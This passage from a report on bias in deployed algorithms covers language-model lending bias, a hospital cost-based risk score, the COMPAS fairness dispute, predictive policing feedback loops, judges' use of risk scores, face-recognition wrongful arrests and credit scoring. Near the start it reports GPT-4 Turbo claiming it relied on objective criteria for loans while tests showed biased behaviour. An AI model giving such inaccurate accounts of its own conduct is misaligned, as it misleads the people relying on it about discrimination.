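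Training after pretraining further complicates the explanation. Hofmann and colleagues found that training on human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer, reduced openly stated prejudice but not the response to dialect, so the gap between the two grew. A model's statements about its own fairness are therefore poor evidence of how it behaves. When Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loans, it replied that it relied on objective criteria.

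Explicit labels can have a larger effect than hidden signals such as names. In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, stating a person's race widened the approval gap far more than using a name did. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) also found that most models showed less net bias when names replaced explicit labels.

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced prejudice from its pretraining text, that later training pushed newer models too far in the other direction, and that better methods then brought models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account. The gap was 2.1 points in favour of white-sounding names in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.6 points in favour of Black-sounding names in GPT-4o mini, and close to zero in GPT-5.4 mini. But only one of the 14 models dated from 2023, and developers may also have changed the pretraining text between releases.

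The mortgage results are hard to explain as models simply copying lenders. Agarwal and colleagues note that lenders cite inadequate collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants, whereas the models cited it more often for minority neighbourhoods. One model, adapted for finance, also cited credit history more often for those neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history. It may have drawn on a broader association between race and wealth. The comparison with lenders is indirect because the lending pattern concerns the applicant's race, not the neighbourhood's racial makeup.

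## Deployed systems in healthcare

Audits and paired tests measure how a model performs on cases that researchers chose. Records from a hospital that already uses a model can also show who gets care because of it. Outsiders seldom see both the records and the model, because companies usually keep their algorithms private. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, however, could examine a commercial algorithm's inputs and scores, the label its developer chose, and what later happened to the patients.

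### A score that predicted costs instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers use the algorithm to help choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, similar tools assess roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The academic hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were in the top 3%. For other patients in the top 45%, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

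The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. It did not use race. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
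|---|---|---|
| Average cost in the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, at the cut-off for automatic enrolment | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was a well-calibrated predictor of cost for both groups, but at the cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. At the same score, they also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

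Even a perfect prediction of cost would understate Black patients' needs, because Black patients generated an average of $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. If each illness led to $2,000 of spending for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients, a predicted cost of $8,000 would correspond to four illnesses in a white patient and five in a Black patient.

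Black patients had lower costs than white patients for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Black and white patients with the same total spending therefore had different levels of need.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that spending may be lower because insurance does not remove obstacles such as a lack of transport or childcare, and because Black patients may trust doctors less or receive worse treatment from them. The researchers cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

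To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's records, excluding race, and changed only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients with the top 3% of scores among those whose records were not used for training. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
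|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Switching from total costs to chronic illnesses nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. The new top group accounted for a smaller share of the hospital's spending and a larger share of its patients' illness.

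The experiment suggests that the main problem was a wrong label rather than missing data. If the main problem had been too few Black patients, the original score should have predicted their costs poorly, but it did not. The new models, trained on the same patients with different labels, also selected very different groups. More records of Black patients' spending would have made the cost predictions more precise without making cost a better measure of illness.

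The paper's abstract reports a larger effect, with a remedy raising the proportion of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation that replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses from the year that the score was supposed to predict, which no model could know in advance. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

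Neither figure measures how many patients would have become healthier. Hospitals assume that the people with the greatest needs benefit most from care management, but the study did not test that assumption.

Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of scores, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%. But enrolment was not entirely up to doctors, as it also depended on administrative factors such as which clinic a patient attended. The score also influenced which patients they considered, so the records can't show whom they would have chosen without it.

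The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. Using a label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped that other companies would make similar changes, but in 2023 Obermeyer said in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias* that many of the algorithms used for this purpose had "this huge bias".

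### Illness that never enters the record

Obermeyer and colleagues detected the problem with the cost label by comparing it with diagnoses and laboratory results, but those records are incomplete too. In Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health's *Rooting Out AI's Biases*, the researcher Kadija Ferryman points out that people have medical records only if they have been able to get care, and that cost, travel time and distrust keep some groups away. A model trained to predict diagnosed illnesses may therefore still underestimate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

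Doctors also miss illnesses in patients who do reach a hospital. In the podcast The Other 80, Obermeyer gives the example of heart attacks, which emergency doctors sometimes miss even though they learn from their first day never to do so. If nobody discovers the mistake, the patient's record will not mention a heart attack, and a developer may use the record as an example of a healthy heart.

Unequal testing can distort the labels, as an invented example shows. Two groups of 1,000 emergency patients each include 100 people having a heart attack. Doctors test 400 people in group A and find 80 of the heart attacks, but they test only 200 in group B and find 60.

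| Heart attack rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Rate in the records if untested patients count as healthy | 8% | 6% |
| Rate in the records if the developer leaves out untested patients | 20% | 30% |

Doctors tested only the more obvious cases in group B, so a developer who counts untested patients as healthy will train a model to treat B as the lower-risk group. Leaving those patients out will train it to treat B as the higher-risk group. To find the true rates, the hospital would have to test some patients whom doctors would normally send home, or follow up on what happened to them.

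The first model could also make the problem worse if the hospital used it to decide whom to test. The hospital might then test even fewer people in group B. The next year's records would contain fewer of their heart attacks and seem to confirm that they were at low risk.

A faulty measurement can hide an illness even when the patient gets a test. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Sjoding and colleagues reported in 2020 that these devices gave falsely high readings more often for Black patients than for white patients. Suppose an oximeter reads three percentage points too high for one group, and a hospital gives oxygen to anyone with a reading below 90%. A patient in that group whose true level is 88% will have a reading of 91% and won't get oxygen. If the hospital's readings are used to train a model to predict low oxygen, this patient will be labeled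 as having a normal level.

Comparing the device's readings with blood samples would reveal the error. A model trained to predict deaths could also learn to correct for it, because patients in the affected group would be at greater risk than others with the same reading. The model would need some information about skin colour or race to do this. Removing that information can protect a group from biased labels, but here it would prevent the model from correcting a biased measurement. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) therefore gives hospitals criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry as a variable, instead of recommending that they always delete it.

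Even an accurate prediction can lead to worse care if a clinic responds to it badly. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How to Understand and Fix Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Health Tools* (2022) discusses software that predicts which patients will miss an appointment, so that the clinic can book a second person into the same slot. If both arrive, they wait or get a rushed visit. People without reliable transport may be more likely to miss appointments, so those who do attend could get worse service because others like them missed theirs. Pew's article recommends predicting what would help each patient attend, such as transport, a reminder or a video appointment.

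### Comparing models with clinicians

A model with unequal error rates could still improve care if clinicians make more mistakes than it does. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies, covering 209,772 patients, of models that regulators had approved or hospitals were using. The table gives average accuracy for models and clinicians judging the same cases.

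| Patients | Models | Clinicians | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 81.7% | 77.8% | yes |
| Same country or city as the model's development | 82.9% | 77.3% | yes |
| Different country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | no |
| White and Asian patients | 82.0% | 78.1% | yes |
| Black and multiracial patients | 79.7% | 79.2% | no |
| High- and upper-middle-income countries | 81.6% | 77.5% | yes |
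| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | no |

Location had the clearest effect. Models were almost nine points less accurate outside the country or city where researchers had developed them, while clinicians were only one point less accurate on the same cases. This suggests the cases were not much harder in general. But the two sets of studies may have covered different diseases, and the averages can't show whether patients, equipment or record-keeping caused the drop.

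The evidence on race is weaker. Models significantly outperformed clinicians for white and Asian patients but not for Black and multiracial patients. This does not prove that the models worked worse for Black and multiracial patients, and Chen, Li and Lin found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. They inferred race from the country when a study did not report it, so some of the comparison is between countries rather than between patients in the same hospital.

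The review concludes that models may perform about as well as clinicians in underrepresented groups, and could therefore be useful where doctors are scarce. The evidence from poorer countries can't establish this, because only about eight studies came from lower-middle-income countries and none came from low-income countries. In those studies, the models were 5.5 points less accurate than clinicians, but there were so few studies that the true difference could easily favour either the models or the clinicians.

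Disparities in clinicians' performance also vary by task. In this review, their average accuracy was slightly higher for Black and multiracial patients than for white and Asian patients, but in the dermatology audit by Daneshjou and colleagues, dermatologists had lower sensitivity on dark skin than on light skin. A hospital therefore can't know whether a model or its own staff will perform more equally across groups without testing both on the same patients.

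Published studies rarely make such a test possible. The reviewers found 510 studies of models in clinical use but excluded 339 because information about the patients or the model's performance was incomplete. Only 83 of the remaining 171 reported how many patients were male and female. Almost two thirds of those 83 had a moderate or large imbalance between the sexes, but men were the majority in only about half of the unbalanced studies. Readers also cannot tell from the number of women in a study how often the model was wrong about them.

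The review covers only studies published by January 2024 and excludes many of the products that hospitals now use most. In *SHP Launches Podcast on Questions Reshaping Health Policy* (Duff-Brown, 2026), the Stanford health policy professor Michelle Mello says that hospitals have mainly adopted software that writes up conversations with patients and software that handles billing. The note-writing software depends on speech recognition, so the racial gaps that Koenecke and colleagues measured could lead to errors in medical notes.

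High accuracy on past records does not show that a model improves patients' health. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, call for studies that follow new patients, analyse subgroups and continue after a hospital starts using a model. Such studies have to allow for the model's own effects. If a high score gets a patient extra care that prevents a crisis, the prediction will look like a false alarm. Obermeyer and colleagues checked for this problem and ruled out a large effect of the care programme on their health measures.

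### Rules in the United States and Britain

Michigan Public (2023) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration was asking developers where their training data came from and what they had done to reduce bias. The federal office for health information technology had proposed that developers tell clinicians more about the data behind an algorithm, a disclosure its chief privacy officer compared to a nutrition label. To find the flaw in the cost score, hospitals would have needed to know more than who was in the training data. They would also have needed to know that the score was trained to predict cost, and to compare the scores with patients' illnesses.

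In 2024, the US health department issued a rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that banned discrimination through tools used in patient-care decisions. It also required hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The cost score did not use race, so a hospital that checked only whether a tool used race would have missed the problem.

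Federal requirements have since become narrower, according to Runquist. Runquist addresses hospital leaders because they decide which products to buy. Among other things, Runquist advises them to demand information from vendors before a purchase, offering sample contract clauses for this, and to make disparities visible once a tool is in use. Most of the evidence behind this advice concerns bias against Black patients, and Runquist identifies gaps in research on other groups.

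Hospitals can also seek voluntary certification, but Mello warns that a voluntary system will be uneven, according to Duff-Brown. Good oversight costs money, which is a particular problem for rural hospitals facing Medicaid cuts. Patients at hospitals with the smallest budgets could therefore be the least likely to benefit from checks for bias.

In Britain, individual National Health Service (NHS) trusts decide which AI tools to adopt, and the government expects them to ensure equitable access. A health minister said in January 2026 that the government had not centrally assessed how the growing use of AI in the NHS affects equality, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, the NHS Race and Health Observatory called on the NHS to build racial equity into its use of AI and to involve patients from diverse communities early (*Observatory urges race equity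 to be central to the future of AI*, 2026).

That same week, a national commission published its recommendations for regulating medical AI (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The commission noted that AI products may "perform differently in different settings" (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). Its proposals include continuous monitoring of products in use, public access to safety information and stronger powers to protect patients (Royal College of Radiologists, *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*). These are recommendations to the government and the medical devices regulator, not rules in force. Monitoring would reveal a gap in performance between ethnic groups only if hospitals recorded patients' ethnicity and reported the results for each group.

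## Deployed systems in criminal justice

Police and courts want to predict crime, but their records consist mainly of arrests, charges and convictions, and many crimes lead to none of these. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, usually by arresting someone. A model trained on such records reflects whom the police catch as well as who offends. If officers watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, the same offence is more likely to enter the records there.

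Unequal policing can affect a model's inputs as well as its labels. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) points out that a defendant's number of earlier convictions may reflect racial differences in policing and prosecution as much as actual crime.

The records also don't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose 30% of defendants in each of two groups would reoffend if released. If judges detain the riskiest half of group A and nobody in group B, the released members of A will reoffend less often than those of B. A developer who trains a model only on released defendants will then wrongly conclude that group A is safer.

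### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about a risk score was mostly about how to measure fairness, not about these gaps in the records. The US company Northpointe makes COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software that turns answers to a questionnaire into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, most people entering jail answer the questionnaire, and the county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

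ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a score of 5 or more ("medium" or "high") as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table gives their results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

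| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Score of 5 or more, among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Score of 4 or less, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a score of 5 or more (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score.

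Northpointe emphasised the last row. A judge doesn't know who will reoffend and sees only the score. A score of 5 or more meant roughly the same risk for defendants of either race. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. According to Chouldechova, other researchers who checked calibration found that the same score corresponded to about the same chance of a new arrest in both groups.

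Chouldechova found that large gaps in error rates remained when the threshold for high risk was raised to 8 from 5, which some critics had argued was too low. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious mistake. ProPublica had meant to exclude everyone whose records covered less than two years, but it kept many of those who had been arrested again. This raised the share of people in the data with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the base rates and the precision but hardly affects the false positive rates or the share of reoffenders with low scores, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

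Northpointe's defence is weaker for sex than for race. Of the people with high scores, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, so a judge who interpreted a high score the same way for both sexes would overestimate the risk from women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why the two tests of fairness conflict

Chouldechova proved that no choice of threshold could have satisfied both sides. If p is a group's base rate, v is the precision and s is the sensitivity, then

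false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Suppose a score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of its flags are correct. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, 500 will reoffend, and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of all flags, so the score flags 500 people in total, including 200 who will not reoffend. The false positive rate is 200 out of the 500 people who will not reoffend, or 40%.

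In a second group of 1,000, the base rate is 35%. The score flags 210 of the 350 people who will reoffend. At the same precision as in the first group, that means 350 flags in total, 140 of them false. These false flags fall among the 650 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is only 22%. The score is equally sensitive and equally precise in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are almost twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. This would be true even if every record were correct and the developer had unlimited data on both groups.

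The formula also suggests how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates. If COMPAS had had the same sensitivity and precision for Black defendants as for white defendants, Black defendants' higher base rate would have produced a false positive rate of 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants. The actual rate for Black defendants was 45%, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

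Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
- People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, because a calibrated score must average to the base rate in each group. Suppose people who will reoffend have an average score of 0.6 in both of two groups. Those who will not reoffend must then average 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 50%, because 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, but about 0.22 in a group with a base rate of 35%. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions cannot all hold even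 approximately unless prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies equally to a judge who estimates risks without software.

A court therefore has to choose which measure matters more. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that without calibration, a score of 7 could mean a higher risk in one group than in another, which would give judges an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by race. They also describe the case for balanced scores, which is that harmless people in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to deserve their higher scores.

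Chouldechova argues that the choice should depend on what happens to people with high scores. If a court jails only people with high scores, a Black defendant who would not reoffend is almost twice as likely to go to jail as a white defendant who would not reoffend either. By contrast, the US federal courts have a score meant to help probation officers decide who needs more support. A high score can then be an advantage, and people whose scores are too low can miss out on that support.

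Equalising one measure also makes another worse. If COMPAS had lowered Black defendants' false positive rate to the white defendants' 23%, with precision at the white defendants' 59%, it would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%. Chouldechova suggests that it may be better to let precision differ somewhat between the groups, for example by using a different threshold for each.

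COMPAS may have had other problems besides the conflict between the measures. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a score of 5 or more were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. Risk scores generally do not use race, but many use employment, housing or education, which can act as proxies for it.

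### What arrest records cannot reveal

Neither side's calculations could detect a separate problem, biased labels. Suppose that half of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A and 60% of those in group B. The recorded reoffending rates will be 40% and 30%. A score that predicts arrests accurately will be higher on average for group A and will pass a calibration test, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

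The same records could result if 40% of A and 30% of B reoffended and police caught all of them. The labels would then be correct, and the court would only have to choose between measures of fairness. In the case of unequal arrests, the score exaggerates the difference between the groups. Chouldechova acknowledges that her results could be misleading if police were more likely to catch reoffenders of one race, because the Broward County data contain arrests, not offences. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside police records, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they committed or suffered.

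### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Arrest data can become more distorted over time if police use them to decide where to patrol. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this with drug crimes in Oakland, California. They combined a national drug-use survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents, and estimated that drug users were spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But police records for 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

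Lum and Isaac then ran the records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police. The algorithm is adapted from earthquake models. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate of further crimes nearby, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. For every day of 2011, the researchers noted which parts of the city the algorithm would have marked for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

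In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already selected.

No police officer acted on these predictions. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* explains that the simulations also depend on the survey and on the assumption that people commit drug crimes where they live. Some of the arrests may have been concentrated where people bought and sold drugs rather than where they lived.

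PredPol replied that it avoided predicting drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the researchers say that their data were a version of the police department's crime reports, the kind of record that PredPol used. But drug crimes are more likely than burglaries to appear in those records because an officer went looking for them, since victims report most burglaries and a drug deal usually has no victim to call the police.

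*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback mathematically. In its model, one officer patrols two areas, and an urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each area. Each day, the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes future visits to the area more likely.

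If the areas have equal crime rates, the share of visits to each eventually settles at a value that depends on chance and on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. That value is not necessarily half, so the officer may never learn that the areas are equally dangerous. If one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the officer will eventually spend almost all of the time in the second, because each visit there adds slightly more balls on average and the advantage keeps growing.

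Reports from residents weaken this effect because they arrive no matter where officers are sent. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the area with the lower rate has 47.6% of the crime and should receive the same share of visits. According to Ensign and colleagues' formula, it receives 46.4% if residents' reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, but only 29% if discoveries have 95% of the weight. Feedback should therefore be a much bigger problem for crimes that police discover than for crimes that the public reports. Ensign and colleagues also prove that adjusting the data before they enter the algorithm can prevent the runaway effect.

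The model leaves out much of real policing. For example, it assumes that patrols don't deter crime and that the officer follows the predictions. Evidence from the field is less alarming, but it concerns crimes that the public reports. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, examined arrests during a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Each day, officers received a map marking 20 small areas for extra patrols. An algorithm drew the map on about half of the 510 days, chosen at random, and a police analyst drew it on the rest.

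The racial makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the marked areas and days when it didn't. Arrests within those areas were about twice as high when the algorithm chose them, but so was crime, and arrests per crime were the same or lower. The algorithm used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be warranted if police use data on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion over.

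The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have been biased themselves. A finding of no difference therefore means only that the algorithm did not make the racial pattern of arrests detectably worse; the pattern may still have been unfair. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same places, so the trial could not measure a distortion that built up over years and affected both maps. The Markup (2021) notes that PredPol's founders carried out this research and that crime-prediction programs have not publicly released their raw data.

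Some police forces predict which people will be involved in crime instead of where it will happen. Lum and Isaac describe Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man in Chicago with no violent criminal record. In 2013, a police commander came to his home to warn him against committing crimes because he was one of about 400 people on a "heat list" the department had compiled from arrest data and locations.

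### What judges do with the scores

Supporters of risk scores argue that a statistical model could make fewer mistakes than judges do. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and other researchers published a simulation in which an algorithm decided which defendants to detain before trial. Stevenson and Doleac report its main result, that crime could fall by up to 24% without an increase in the jail population. The simulation also suggested that an algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time. If judges currently jail many low-risk defendants while releasing dangerous ones, detaining some of the dangerous defendants instead would make the public safer and could benefit the groups whose risk judges overestimate.

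This kind of simulation requires an estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if released. It also assumes that courts follow the algorithm, but judges usually receive a score and make their own decisions. Stevenson and Doleac studied what happened when Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. The aim for nonviolent crimes was to keep many people with low scores out of jail and prison.

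Judges paid attention to the scores. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cut-off for a recommendation of leniency with offenders just above it. The two groups were otherwise similar, but those just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. However, judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep someone out of jail or prison.

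The researchers then compared how sentences changed for people who were eligible for a score and for people who were not. Sentences rose for nonviolent offenders with high scores and fell for those with low ones, so overall incarceration did not change. The researchers also found no robust evidence that reoffending declined. In the version of the study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac likewise found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

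One explanation is that judges had goals besides preventing crime. Young people reoffend more often, so they had higher scores, but judges tend to consider them less to blame for their crimes. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points compared with older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. An apparent prediction error in a simulation may therefore be deliberate leniency, in which case the possible gains from better predictions are smaller than they seem.

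Reoffending is also hard for anyone to predict. Stevenson and Doleac found that even their own model explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants. The participants predicted reoffending with 62% accuracy, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Much of the error is probably noise, which more data would not reduce.

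Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities in Virginia as a whole, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences compared with those of white defendants. Disparities increased in the courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Equal calibration could not have prevented this difference in leniency, because it arose after the software had produced the scores.

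An experiment with hypothetical cases found a similar problem with income. According to *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, giving judges an estimate of a defendant's risk lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants, but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones.

Risk scores can also have unintended effects. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, but sex offenders' sentences became shorter overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected lenient judges from political blame if the person later reoffended.

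### Wrongful arrests after face recognition searches

Police also use face recognition to identify suspects from security camera footage. The audits by NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory found that false matches are much more common for some groups. How often false matches lead to wrongful arrests depends on the match threshold police choose and what they do with a match.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States in recent years. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that a Florida man is suing several police agencies over such an arrest. The true number could be higher, because an innocent person may never learn that software led the police to them, or may plead guilty. Without records of all police searches, a list of known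 cases also can't show how often searches go wrong, or whether they go wrong more often for one race.

In several of these cases, the police made the software's mistake much worse. A search can return people who merely look like the suspect, so officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest. One man they arrested, a 38-year-old father, lost $45,000 and was separated from his daughter for a time under a court order. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, attributes his case and similar ones to faulty use of face recognition and a lack of investigative rigour.

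In 2024, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year when he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, who works for the police department in Florence, Kentucky. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also found that the detective did not have automatic immunity at this stage.

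The ruling allows the lawsuit to continue but does not decide whether the detective is liable. Osorio alleges in the complaint that the department's policy already allowed officers to use matches only as leads, not to establish a suspect's identity. If so, the policy did not prevent the arrest. More accurate software would reduce false matches, but an officer who checks where a suspect was at the time of the crime can catch an error whatever its cause.

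## Credit scoring and lending

Lenders have a better label to learn from than courts do, because a lender knows whether a borrower has paid, while an arrest depends partly on where the police are looking. US lenders report payments to three private credit bureaus. Credit scores come from models trained on these records, usually to predict whether a person will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt in the next two years. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) explain in *Credit Scores* that the models consider past payments, amounts owed, the length and variety of a person's borrowing, and recent applications. US law bars the models from using race, sex, salary or location.

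Some people have a thin credit file, with few accounts or a short history, and others have too little on file to get a score at all. Albanesi and Vamossy cite an official estimate that 11% of US consumers have no score, and that these consumers are disproportionately young, poor or from minority groups.

The records also don't show whether the applicants lenders refused would have repaid. Suppose a bank lends to people with short credit histories only if they have well-paid jobs. Most of those borrowers will repay, and a model trained only on their records may associate a short history with low risk. It will then underestimate the risk for people with short histories and poorly paid jobs, whom the bank turned away.

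### How much less accurate the scores are

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied both gaps using credit records of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. They linked the records to property deeds and a marketing database, inferred minority status from names and addresses, and used a credit bureau's estimates of income. "Low-income" meant the bottom quarter of the sample. "Minority" combined every racial and ethnic minority, so the results can't show whether scores work better for some of these groups than for others.

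The researchers assumed that a lender had rejected an applicant if no new mortgage appeared within nine months. To estimate how risky these applicants were, the researchers checked whether they later fell 90 days behind on credit cards, car loans or home-equity loans. They could do this for most of the applicants because 91% had some other form of credit.

Whether people keep up with other debts is a rough proxy for whether they would keep up with a mortgage. Among approved applicants, 42% of those who fell behind on other debts also fell behind on their mortgage, compared with 4% of those who kept up with other debts. But nearly two thirds of the people who fell behind on their mortgage had kept up with their other debts.

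VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had an AUROC of 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for everyone else. The gap by income was larger, with AUROCs of 0.787 for low-income applicants and 0.868 for the rest.

Blattner and Nelson then tested whether a better model would close these gaps. They trained several models on 364,979 applicants, 23% of them from minorities. The table gives AUROC on a separate test set for the commercial score and for their most accurate type of model, which combines many decision trees and uses 219 features.

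| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Higher-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.830 | 0.744 |
| New model, trained on everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.891 | 0.814 |
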